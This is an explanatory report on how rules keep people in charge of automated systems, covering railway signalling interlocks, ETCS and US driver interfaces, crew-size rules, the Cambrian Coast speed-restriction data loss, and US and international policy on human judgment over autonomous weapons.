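The report suggests a lock that would disable the substitute signal whenever a train in the opposite direction has permission to leave. The interlocking was already using this information to hold the main signal at stop. With this lock, neither substitute signal would have lit, whatever the signaller believed.

German railways once had something similar. *Das Ersatzsignal* (Pachl, 2018) traces the substitute signal, which lets a train pass a stop signal without a written order, to trials on the Berlin suburban railway in the 1920s, where dictating written orders held up closely spaced trains. At first, engineers could wire it to work only with a secured route. A wartime order in 1943 made the version without this condition standard, and in 1948 the railway administration in the British and American zones allowed it at almost all main signals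 to speed up traffic. Most other railways require a train that passes a stop signal in this way to run on sight. In the Netherlands and North America, the equivalent signal also needs a locked route. ETCS has no equivalent of the German signal.

The case against a lock is that the substitute signal exists for times when the interlocking is wrong. If a fault left the opposite direction locked after a train had gone, the lock would disable the substitute signal and the signaller would have to issue a written order. In Germany such an order could also let a train pass without running on sight, so a signaller who was convinced that the line was empty could have made the same mistake in writing.

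At Bad Aibling, the time taken to dictate an order might alone have prevented the collision. The eastbound train left less than a minute and a half before the westbound one. If the signaller had still been dictating at 06:45, the westbound train would have moved onto the single track and his panel would have shown that section in red, as occupied. Such a delay would not protect trains in every case, because the second train might leave later.

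Switzerland deals with this by slowing the first train over the affected section after a fault. That train must run on sight, even if the signaller has cleared the main signal and the panel shows the track as free. Pachl argues that most of the dangerous mistakes happen during the change from normal to degraded working, when the signaller is surprised and under pressure. He recommends that Germany either give up the substitute signal or order the first train to run on sight before using it. He knows of no harm to Swiss punctuality, which is among the best in Europe. The rule may still have drawbacks, but the Swiss experience shows that a busy railway can operate with it.

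Running on sight alone would not have prevented the collision at Bad Aibling. The westbound driver had a proceed signal and would have come round the curve at normal speed, even if the eastbound train had been crawling. The lock is the stronger protection for two trains heading towards each other, but it needs a slow written procedure as a backup for when the lock is faulty.

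## How do rail rules shape what drivers and dispatchers see and do?

The panel at Bad Aibling did not show the signaller which way trains had permission to run. Rules for drivers' displays are much more detailed than the rules for that panel were. European rules prescribe what an ETCS screen shows and where, while US regulations set design principles and leave the layout to suppliers. Rail rules also cover how equipment checks that a driver is responding, which tasks people keep as trains become automatic, and how many people must be on board. A well-designed screen can still show wrong information. In Wales in 2017, the signallers' screen showed speed restrictions as in force while trains were running without them.

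### One screen for every ETCS train

The ETCS screen, or driver-machine interface, has the same main areas on every train. According to the European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of its drivers' handbook, these areas show the distance to the next target, the speed, supplementary driving information, a plan of the line ahead, monitoring information and the menu. Most symbols also have a fixed place. The symbol for the current mode, such as full supervision or on sight, always appears in the same box in the speed area, and a request to acknowledge a new mode always appears in the same box in the supplementary area. The specification also fixes sounds, including one for exceeding the permitted speed and one for new information.

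The screen also checks what drivers enter. It marks technically impossible values in red and operationally unlikely ones in yellow. If a combination of values fails an operational check, the driver can accept it only by holding the button for two seconds. This makes accidental confirmation less likely, but it will not stop a driver who wrongly believes the values are correct.

Europe has one interface so that trains can cross borders and equipment from different suppliers can work together. The industry group that maintains the ETCS specifications had eight full members in 2021 (McKinley and Kozol, 2021, *Safety-Critical HMIs*). If each supplier designed its own screen, drivers who changed trains would have to learn several layouts and might misread an unfamiliar one in an emergency.

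A common interface also allows a common safety analysis. McKinley and Kozol explain that the European specifications allow a display to show a false speed at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 1.35 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 2. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each ran 4,000 hours a year could meet this limit and still show a false speed about three times a year. The limit is looser than SIL 4 because the analysis takes into account other barriers to an accident. A stricter limit, also in the SIL 2 range, applies to the display falsely commanding ETCS to disconnect itself from the brakes.

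North American railroads have generally not required safety-certified displays, because designers reasoned that the train control system would still brake the train if the display was wrong. McKinley and Kozol point out that drivers also use these screens to enter information. A false button press could register in the on-board computer as a dispatcher's permission to pass a stop signal, or a track gang's permission to enter a work zone. Kozol's employer sells safety displays, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is a good one because the computer cannot correct a false permission that it has no other way to check.

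### When a driver does not answer

When ETCS switches a moving train to on-sight mode, it prompts the driver to acknowledge the change. If the driver has not done so within five seconds of the change, ETCS applies the service brake until they do. The European Railway Agency's handbook sets no penalty for ignoring a request to confirm that the track ahead is free.

The difference makes sense because a driver who acknowledges on-sight mode accepts a new duty to look out for obstacles, and a train should not keep going if its driver may not have noticed that duty. Confirming that the track is free gives the system information that may let it extend the train's permission. Without that information, the existing limits stay in place. The driver's silence does not loosen the limits on the train in either case. However, an acknowledgement proves only that the driver pressed the button, not that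 the driver has started to look.

Drivers also have to know which tasks the train will do by itself. The European Railway Agency's *Announced Track conditions (TKC)* gives different symbols for automatic and manual actions. One symbol means the train will lower its pantograph (the arm that collects current from the overhead wire), and another means the driver must lower it.

A symbol can also show what the track requires rather than what the train has done. On a section where the main power switch must be off, the screen shows the same symbol whether or not the driver has switched it off, so the symbol does not confirm that the switch is off. According to the handbook, the driver should use other instruments to find the switch's actual position.

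### What US designers must do

The US equivalent is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 236*, which sets design criteria for the interfaces of computer-based signalling and positive train control. It defines an operator as anyone meant to receive information from the product, give it information or maintain it. The definition can cover dispatchers and technicians as well as the engineer driving the train.

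The appendix treats over-reliance on automation as a design problem. Designers must give operators active tasks. The system must promptly report what the automation is doing and why, warn operators before they need to act, and even out their workload. Designers must also study how operators make critical decisions and test whether any decision aid saves time or improves those decisions. A safety-critical control must require more than one deliberate action to activate.

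Some of the criteria are very specific. Operators should have to remember no more than three "chunks" of information at once, and a group of displays may use no more than seven colours. Others are hard to apply, such as the appendix's instruction to put critical information in the centre of the operator's view by placing urgent items in the upper left corner.

The system must require the operator to start actions that operate the train and to remain "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. The appendix does not define "in-the-loop", its best-known phrase, or state what may happen after 30 minutes. The rule is probably meant to prevent designs that leave a person idle for long periods and then suddenly require them to act. But a supplier could argue that pressing a button every few minutes is enough, and the text gives an assessor no measure for rejecting that argument. How strictly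 the rule applies is also unclear, because designers must "consider" a list of methods, each worded as something the system "must" do.

Nor does the appendix set a maximum workload or a minimum warning time. Two suppliers could both comply with screens that look nothing alike.

### What a vigilance device can detect

Railways use vigilance devices, which Americans call alerters, to check whether a driver is still responding. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an alerter sounds alarms and flashes lights if it detects no action by the driver for a certain period, then applies the brakes if the driver still does not respond.

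This protects well against a driver who has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep, though not immediately. If an alerter waits 40 seconds on a train travelling at 60 miles an hour, the train will cover two thirds of a mile before the first alarm.

An alerter cannot detect what the driver is thinking about. A driver who resets it out of habit while looking at a phone appears alert, and so does one who has misread a signal and is driving towards another train. The signaller at Bad Aibling was awake and pressing buttons throughout his mistake, so a similar device would not have detected it.

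Automation makes the device less informative. When a person drives, each movement of the throttle or brake is a sign that they are doing the job. With software driving, they make few such movements, so the signs that remain are mostly presses of the reset button. The device cannot detect whether the driver is watching the track, which is their main remaining task.

### Which tasks remain as trains become automatic

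Railways describe automation with grades of automation (GoA), which show how the tasks are divided between people and equipment:

| Grade | Who or what drives | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, without automatic train protection | Drive, obey signals, watch the track and deal with faults |
| GoA1 | A driver, with automatic train protection | The same tasks, but equipment intervenes if the driver breaks a limit |
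| GoA2 | Software, with a driver in the cab | Watch the track, take over when necessary and often control doors and departure |
| GoA3 | Software, with an attendant on board | Help passengers, handle emergencies and sometimes control the doors |
| GoA4 | Software, with no staff needed on board | Supervise from a control centre and send help |

The largest change is from GoA2 to GoA3, when nobody has to sit at the front and watch the track. The railway must then either keep people and objects off the line, for example with fences and platform doors, or fit the train with sensors that can recognise them.

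On main lines in Europe, automatic train operation (ATO) works with ETCS. ATO receives the timetable and route data, works out a speed for each part of the journey, and controls the motors and brakes to follow it. It can also stop the train accurately at a platform and open the doors. The European Railway Agency calls these "non-safety functions", because ETCS still enforces the speed and distance limits and other safe systems cover the remaining risks. ATO cannot command the emergency brake. If it drives too fast, ETCS intervenes as it would with a human driver.

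This division is sensible because suppliers can improve the driving software, for instance to save energy, without having to prove that it will almost never make a mistake. But ETCS enforces limits it receives as data, and that data doesn't include a car stuck on a level crossing, so at GoA2 the driver has to see the car and brake. The handbook covers ATO only at GoA2 and at GoA1, where the driver drives while ATO is not engaged.

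Appendix E would be awkward to apply to the higher grades of automation because it requires an operator to start actions to operate the train, which implies that somebody is at least partly driving. A railroad planning GoA4 would have to argue that a person in a control centre meets this requirement.

### How many people must be on board?

In the United States, the dispute is about whether a second person should be on the train. The engineer does nearly all the work of controlling the train's movement, while the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual problems. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railroads have since moved to one-person crews.

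In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring trains to have at least two crew members by default. The rule exempts some operations, including some passenger trains and trains that an operator drives by remote control. Smaller freight railroads can continue established one-person operations, or start new ones without hazardous materials, by notifying the FRA and meeting conditions such as fitting an alerter. The largest railroads need approval for one-person operations, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. They must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

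Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one, leaving the rule in force. The FRA issued the rule under President Biden, but the Trump administration defended it, and the engineers' union BLET praised that defence. SMART-TD, which represents other train crew, also joined the case on the FRA's side.

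The railroads mainly argued that the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews are less safe. The agency had withdrawn a similar proposal in 2019 for this reason, and the dissenting judge wrote that the FRA had since relied on much the same evidence. The railroads also said that the agency had ignored the wages they could have saved. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* adds that one-person crews have been operating safely.

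The FRA and the unions replied that a second person catches mistakes and can do things that neither the engineer nor the equipment can. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Positive train control sometimes fails, and the FRA listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. According to a former engineer, a young child once stayed on the track despite the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and saved the child's life.

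The accidents the FRA cited are less convincing. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people, but the Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size had contributed. Later that year, two trains collided in North Dakota, each with at least two crew members. The crews helped to contain the fire, but having more people on board had not prevented the crash.

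The majority decided that the FRA had acted reasonably, which is a much easier test to meet than proving that two people are safer. Better data would help, and in 2016 the NTSB asked the FRA to record how many people were in the controlling cab in each accident. For now, the case for a second person is strongest where the job is physical, such as setting hand brakes or clearing a blocked crossing, and weaker where both people would rely on the same screen.

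The rules for dispatchers are also in dispute. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* reports on legislators' effort to keep the rules requiring dispatchers and signal workers to be certified.

### The missing speed restrictions in Wales

The Cambrian lines in Wales were Britain's pilot for ETCS. Trains there receive temporary speed restrictions by radio, and no trackside signs show them. In October 2017 the coastal line had seven such restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

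*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how temporary speed restrictions disappeared. Signallers entered the restrictions at a terminal called GEST, which sent them to the radio block centre. The block centre lost them whenever it restarted, which happened 10 to 12 times a year, so GEST had to resend them each time.

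Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the block centre restarted automatically. GEST did not send the restrictions, but its screen showed them with green flags, indicating that they were in force. The signallers let the trains continue at about 23:19. The next morning, three trains ran over the line and their drivers reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02, a fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported the fault. Nobody was hurt, but a person who would have 20 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h would have only 7.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

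The signallers were supposed to prevent this by comparing the screen with a printed list of restrictions after every restart, before clicking a button to let trains run. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to SIL 2, although the system needed SIL 4, and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

However, the same part of the GEST software both sent the restrictions to the block centre and updated the signallers' screen, and it had stopped working, probably because of a corrupted database. The screen received new data only when something changed, so it kept showing the flags from before the restart. The software also enabled the button, which it should have blocked if the restrictions did not match. The signallers could therefore have done the check correctly and still got the wrong answer.

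An independent display might not have been enough either. The failure rates allowed at SIL 4 are a hundredth of those allowed at SIL 2, so the signallers would have had to catch about 99 of every 100 failed reloads. Comparing seven restrictions with a list is fairly easy, but Swain and Guttmann's general estimate is that checkers miss 10 of every 100 errors.

The way the flags came back that night was a clue to the failure. They normally turn red, disappear and then come back one by one, but this time they all came back at once, already green. Nobody had told the signallers to watch for that. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

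### Why a true display is a safety function

The written requirements required the screen to always show the restrictions actually in force, but did not require this information to reach the screen by a separate route from the one GEST used to send the restrictions. RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain, working from specifications written in France, probably did not know a separate route was necessary. GEST was also outside the part of ETCS covered by the common European specifications, so the certifying body did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked.

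Engineers on a French high-speed line with similar equipment changed the block centre's memory so that it kept restrictions after a restart. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

The green flags stayed green until new data changed them, whereas a track circuit turns the signal to stop when it fails. If the flags had turned red whenever fresh data stopped arriving, the same fault would have delayed some trains instead of misleading the signallers. GEST checked its communication links every half second, but nothing checked that the software between those links was still running.

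If a person must check a screen before releasing trains, wrong information on the screen can lead to an unsafe release, just as a faulty signal can. The screen therefore needs its own safety targets, and its information must not depend on the function that the person is checking. Appendix E requires displays to represent the state of the system accurately, but it sets no failure rate for them and does not require their information to come from an independent source.

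After the incident, the control centre required staff to re-enter the restrictions by hand after each restart and run a test train before normal service resumed. It later replaced this procedure with a second restart, after which staff checked the restrictions on a separate data logger. RAIB recommended a SIL 4 technical solution that did not rely on signallers. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reports that the regulator, ORR, had closed that recommendation by March 2024.

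## What must a person decide before a weapon is used?

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, and sometimes nobody has to choose the particular target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in force since January 2023, permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A commander may be able to meet this standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, and leaving the weapon to find the targets. In 2026 a Senate committee proposed to write the standard into law and specify some of what it requires.

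### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects their targets. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an attack in progress. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected.

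The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire. The operator only has to decide which targets to engage.

EU drone law defines autonomy differently, by whether the pilot can intervene. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if its operator can stop it at any moment. Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. In the Pentagon's terms, a gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed is autonomous, while a drone with advanced image recognition is semi-autonomous if a person picks every target.

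The directive excludes some weapons, including unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and mines. Mines explode without anyone choosing the victim, but other rules govern them.

The US government explained what it means by "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function. It also argued that people can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

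### Two reviews before use

The two senior reviews of a new autonomous weapon take place before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

In the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area commanders intend, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the planned testing is rigorous enough given the harm a mistaken attack could do, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

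For the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. The officials also check the training, the controls and displays, and the final legal review. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

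Formal development starts fairly late, at a set milestone for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others, so research and early prototypes need no senior approval. But a military service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because any weapon made available for operational use counts as fielded.

A weapon also needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This test is hard to apply to software that engineers update often. Each update might seem too minor for a new review, even if together they produce a weapon that the officials never considered.

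### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed installations, ships or vehicles locally against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
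- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming it.

These weapons skip only the senior reviews. They still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review, and they must meet the judgment standard.

The armed services submit weapons for senior review, so they are the first to decide whether a weapon is exempt from it. The Pentagon requires a written record of any exemption. A working group can advise on the decision only if a service or agency asks. A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous, and so exempt, without asking for advice.

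The Deputy Secretary of Defense's waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior reviews. It removes the check by senior officials outside the programme that the weapon meets the judgment standard. The standard itself and the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews still apply, because the waiver clause mentions neither.

### Three weapons under the directive

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Category | Senior reviews |
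|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft with guided missiles | The crew | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Ship's missile defence gun in automatic mode | Software, while the crew supervise | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required, under the local defence exemption |
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | Software | Autonomous | Both required |

A remotely piloted aircraft is not an autonomous weapon as long as its crew choose which vehicle to attack. The crew can still be thousands of miles away, and the aircraft can fly itself and highlight vehicles on a screen. If engineers add a mode in which the aircraft can select targets without the crew, it needs both senior reviews, even if the crew plan to mostly use the older mode.

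The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, is an example of the second type. In automatic mode it detects incoming missiles, judges which are threats and fires. The main human decision is to switch this mode on, although the crew can also stop it. The exemption applies only when the gun is used for local defence, so a commander who wanted it to pick targets ashore by itself would need specific approval. The exemption is also based on the assumption that supervision works, but crews supervising Patriot missile batteries in 2003 failed to prevent attacks on allied aircraft.

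A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radar emissions and dives onto the source. Such a weapon fits none of the exemptions, because it attacks instead of defending and uses lethal force. Giving the operator a button to call off the attack would make the weapon operator-supervised but would not exempt it. If the officials approve the weapon at both reviews, a commander may launch it without approving each attack.

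The same munition could avoid senior review if an operator always selected its specific targets. If an operator sees a column of tanks and launches the munition to hit that column, the weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific target group. If the operator instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model within 20 km, the munition selects the target and is autonomous. The hardware and much of the software could be identical in both cases.

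### The Senate committee's draft law

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

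The draft defines the standard in more detail than the directive does. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its operation. The weapon would need a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and it would have to record its target selection data and logic. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

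The records and the repository may be the most useful additions. Like the railways' recordings of safety conversations, targeting records would help investigators, who could compare what a commander intended with what the software selected. The missing speed restrictions in Wales showed the value of collecting reports of near misses before anyone dies, but a military unit may be reluctant to report problems with a weapon it depends on.

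The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office seems unlikely to manage much more testing with a third of the money.

The "ultimate human responsibility" language came from Senator Mark Kelly's stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, wrote in *Small Wars Journal* (2026) that Congress was responding to concern about legal exposure if autonomous weapons killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Responsibility differs from judgment, however, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having known enough to judge it.

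Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "appropriate" makes the ban unclear, although it sounds stricter than the directive. A lawyer trying to prove that a particular weapon violated the ban would still have to show what level was appropriate.

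### How the underlying bill differs from the directive

Most of the committee's language follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days earlier. The bill shows how difficult it is to turn the directive into a statute.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Three senior officials approve | Under secretary for research and engineering verifies, before prototyping or formal development |
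| Before fielding | Three senior officials approve | The same under secretary verifies, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Skip the senior reviews only | Also outside the bill's general duty to ensure appropriate judgment |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary may waive the senior reviews | Under secretary may temporarily waive the updated legal review |

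The bill is stronger in some ways. The first check would come earlier, and approvals would expire after three years, so officials would have to look again at a weapon whose software had changed gradually. But a single under secretary would do most of the checking, whereas the directive involves three officials with different interests. One of them, the under secretary for policy, whom the bill omits, is less likely to have a stake in a technology's success than the official in charge of research.

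The change to the exemptions is more worrying. Under the directive, a ship's defensive gun is exempt from the senior reviews but must still meet the judgment standard. The Coons–Reed bill would exempt such weapons from both, and would not limit the exemption to local defence. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply to them, and so would the directive unless the Pentagon changed it.

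The bill also defines two "levels of human judgment", but these grade hazard, as the severity categories in *MIL-STD-882E* do, rather than judgment. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. The levels would help officials decide how much scrutiny a weapon deserves, but would not specify what a person must know or decide before using it.

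One exception would allow a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to determine that it is safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative and notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. The exception is reasonable, since a tired supervisor can make a good system perform worse. But a court may strike down the committee veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house of Congress could not overrule the executive without passing a law.

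### Where the bill stands

The committee sent its draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. In July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft.

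The House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act on the evening of 8 December, and the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the two chambers appeared to have different plans for passing the act, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

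The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), promotes autonomy in several places, including sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Neither chamber had voted on it by that evening, so the Senate committee's rules on human judgment had no legal force, and Congress could still enact, change or drop them.

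### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be either real-time supervision or control through limits that people set in advance. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the policy's ethical principles into duties for project teams and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Like Directive 3000.09, it is an internal rule, not a statute.

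The British government has also said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2023 that it adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders cannot easily check the government's statement. A loitering munition that attacks any tank within set limits could be classed as "fully autonomous", or as having context-appropriate human involvement because a person set the limits.

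In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This closely resembles the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive applies to weapons. NATO's members agreed the principles as policy, and nothing in them requires a person to approve each attack.

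The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working on elements of a possible agreement but has not decided whether it should be binding. The group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines different governments' preferred terms. Its mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

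Many countries want to go further. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the group to complete its work with a view to negotiations. Five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

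### Legal review of new weapons

International law already requires many governments to decide whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

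Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Their approval covers the weapon, not each attack. A commander who uses an approved weapon must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

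The reviewers can leave the choice of target to the soldier when the weapon is an ordinary rifle. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so the reviewers need evidence of how well it distinguishes targets from everything else. How well it does this depends heavily on where a commander uses the weapon.

Suppose a munition correctly recognises 95% of the military vehicles it detects and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a desert with 100 military vehicles and ten civilian ones, it would select about 95 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so only about 0.2% of the vehicles it selected would be civilian. On a road with five military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, the same munition with the same error rates would select about five military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so about two thirds of the vehicles it selected would be civilian.

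Lawyers could therefore approve this munition for the desert and prohibit its use near the road. Civilians' safety would then depend on the commander knowing the restriction and having recent information about the traffic. A legal review can also go out of date if engineers retrain the software or the enemy begins using civilian vehicles.

Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require governments to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Two governments could therefore test the same weapon to very different standards and both report that it is lawful.

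### Is "appropriate" too vague?

The US government's case for flexibility is strongest for defensive weapons. If a missile will hit a ship in ten seconds, requiring a sailor to confirm each shot from the ship's gun could delay firing until it is too late, without improving the choice of target. A loitering munition that searches for an hour leaves more time for a person to check the target. A single rule for both would probably be too strict for the gun or too lax for the munition.

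The government also prefers "judgment" to "control" because a person may control a weapon badly. A pilot who steers a bomb by hand has more control than one who enters coordinates into a guided bomb, but may be more likely to hit a house near the target.

Human Rights Watch argues that this standard is too weak and campaigns for a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". In its view, people must understand the weapon and the situation, the weapon must be predictable and reliable, and its use must be limited in time and space. It would ban weapons that by their nature lack such control, and autonomous weapons that target people. It objects that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an attack that nobody intended.

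"Meaningful" by itself is no more precise than "appropriate", and much of what Human Rights Watch wants resembles what the Pentagon's reviewers already have to check, such as limits on time and area. The two disagree more about who decides and whether some weapons are unacceptable however well they perform. The Pentagon writes and interprets the directive, approves the weapons and can waive the reviews, and a treaty would remove some of those decisions from its control.

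In July 2026, the analyst Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. By then, the president had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and members of Congress were proposing competing definitions and standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would cover a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention by an operator or communication with one. The definitions in the directive and in S. 4656, another bill before the U.S. Congress, use "select and engage". Because of the word "or", a literal reading of Schiff's definition would cover the remotely piloted aircraft if its software could identify vehicles by itself, even though the crew chose every target. It could also cover a homing missile that steers itself to a target a pilot has picked.

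A broad definition has the advantage of covering software that strongly influences a human choice, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous and exempts from senior review. But if it covers most modern guided weapons, strict rules based on it would restrict weapons that armed forces have used for decades. In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which replaces "judgment" with "command responsibility" but keeps "appropriate".

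Flexibility is a good reason to let the level vary between weapons, but not to leave it unstated for each weapon. One commander might send a loitering munition to search 5 square kilometres for ten minutes, just after scouts have checked the area. Another might send the same munition to search 500 square kilometres for six hours, without being able to know who will drive into the area. The directive requires the munition to stay within the time and area that its commander intends, but sets no maximum for either. If the officials who approve a weapon had to set those maximums and specify what the commander must know about the area before launch, an investigator could later check whether the commander had complied.

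## How must weapon controls hold an action until a person releases it?

Directive 3000.09 has no general rule that a weapon must wait for a person before it fires. It does cover controls and displays, because a limit on how long or how far a munition may search protects people only if the weapon stays within it and the crew can tell when it does not. Weapons that do wait for a person usually do so because of an engineering safeguard, such as a separate arming switch, or an order that forbids the crew to fire without clearance. Nuclear weapons have much stricter rules, including one against anybody handling them alone.

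### What operators must be able to see and do

The directive requires understandable controls, "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, even those exempt from senior review. In the 2023 revision, the U.S. Department of Defense added the example of showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

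This matters most for weapons with several modes. If one shift leaves a ship's defence system in automatic mode and the next shift believes it will wait for approval, the new crew may discover the mistake only when the system fires.

The directive does not list what "status" includes. A crew would at least need to know whether the weapon is armed, which mode and target it has, and whether their commands still reach it. The directive also sets no time limit for switching a function off, so a clear procedure could still take longer than the attack. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the designers have to work out how many seconds that allows.

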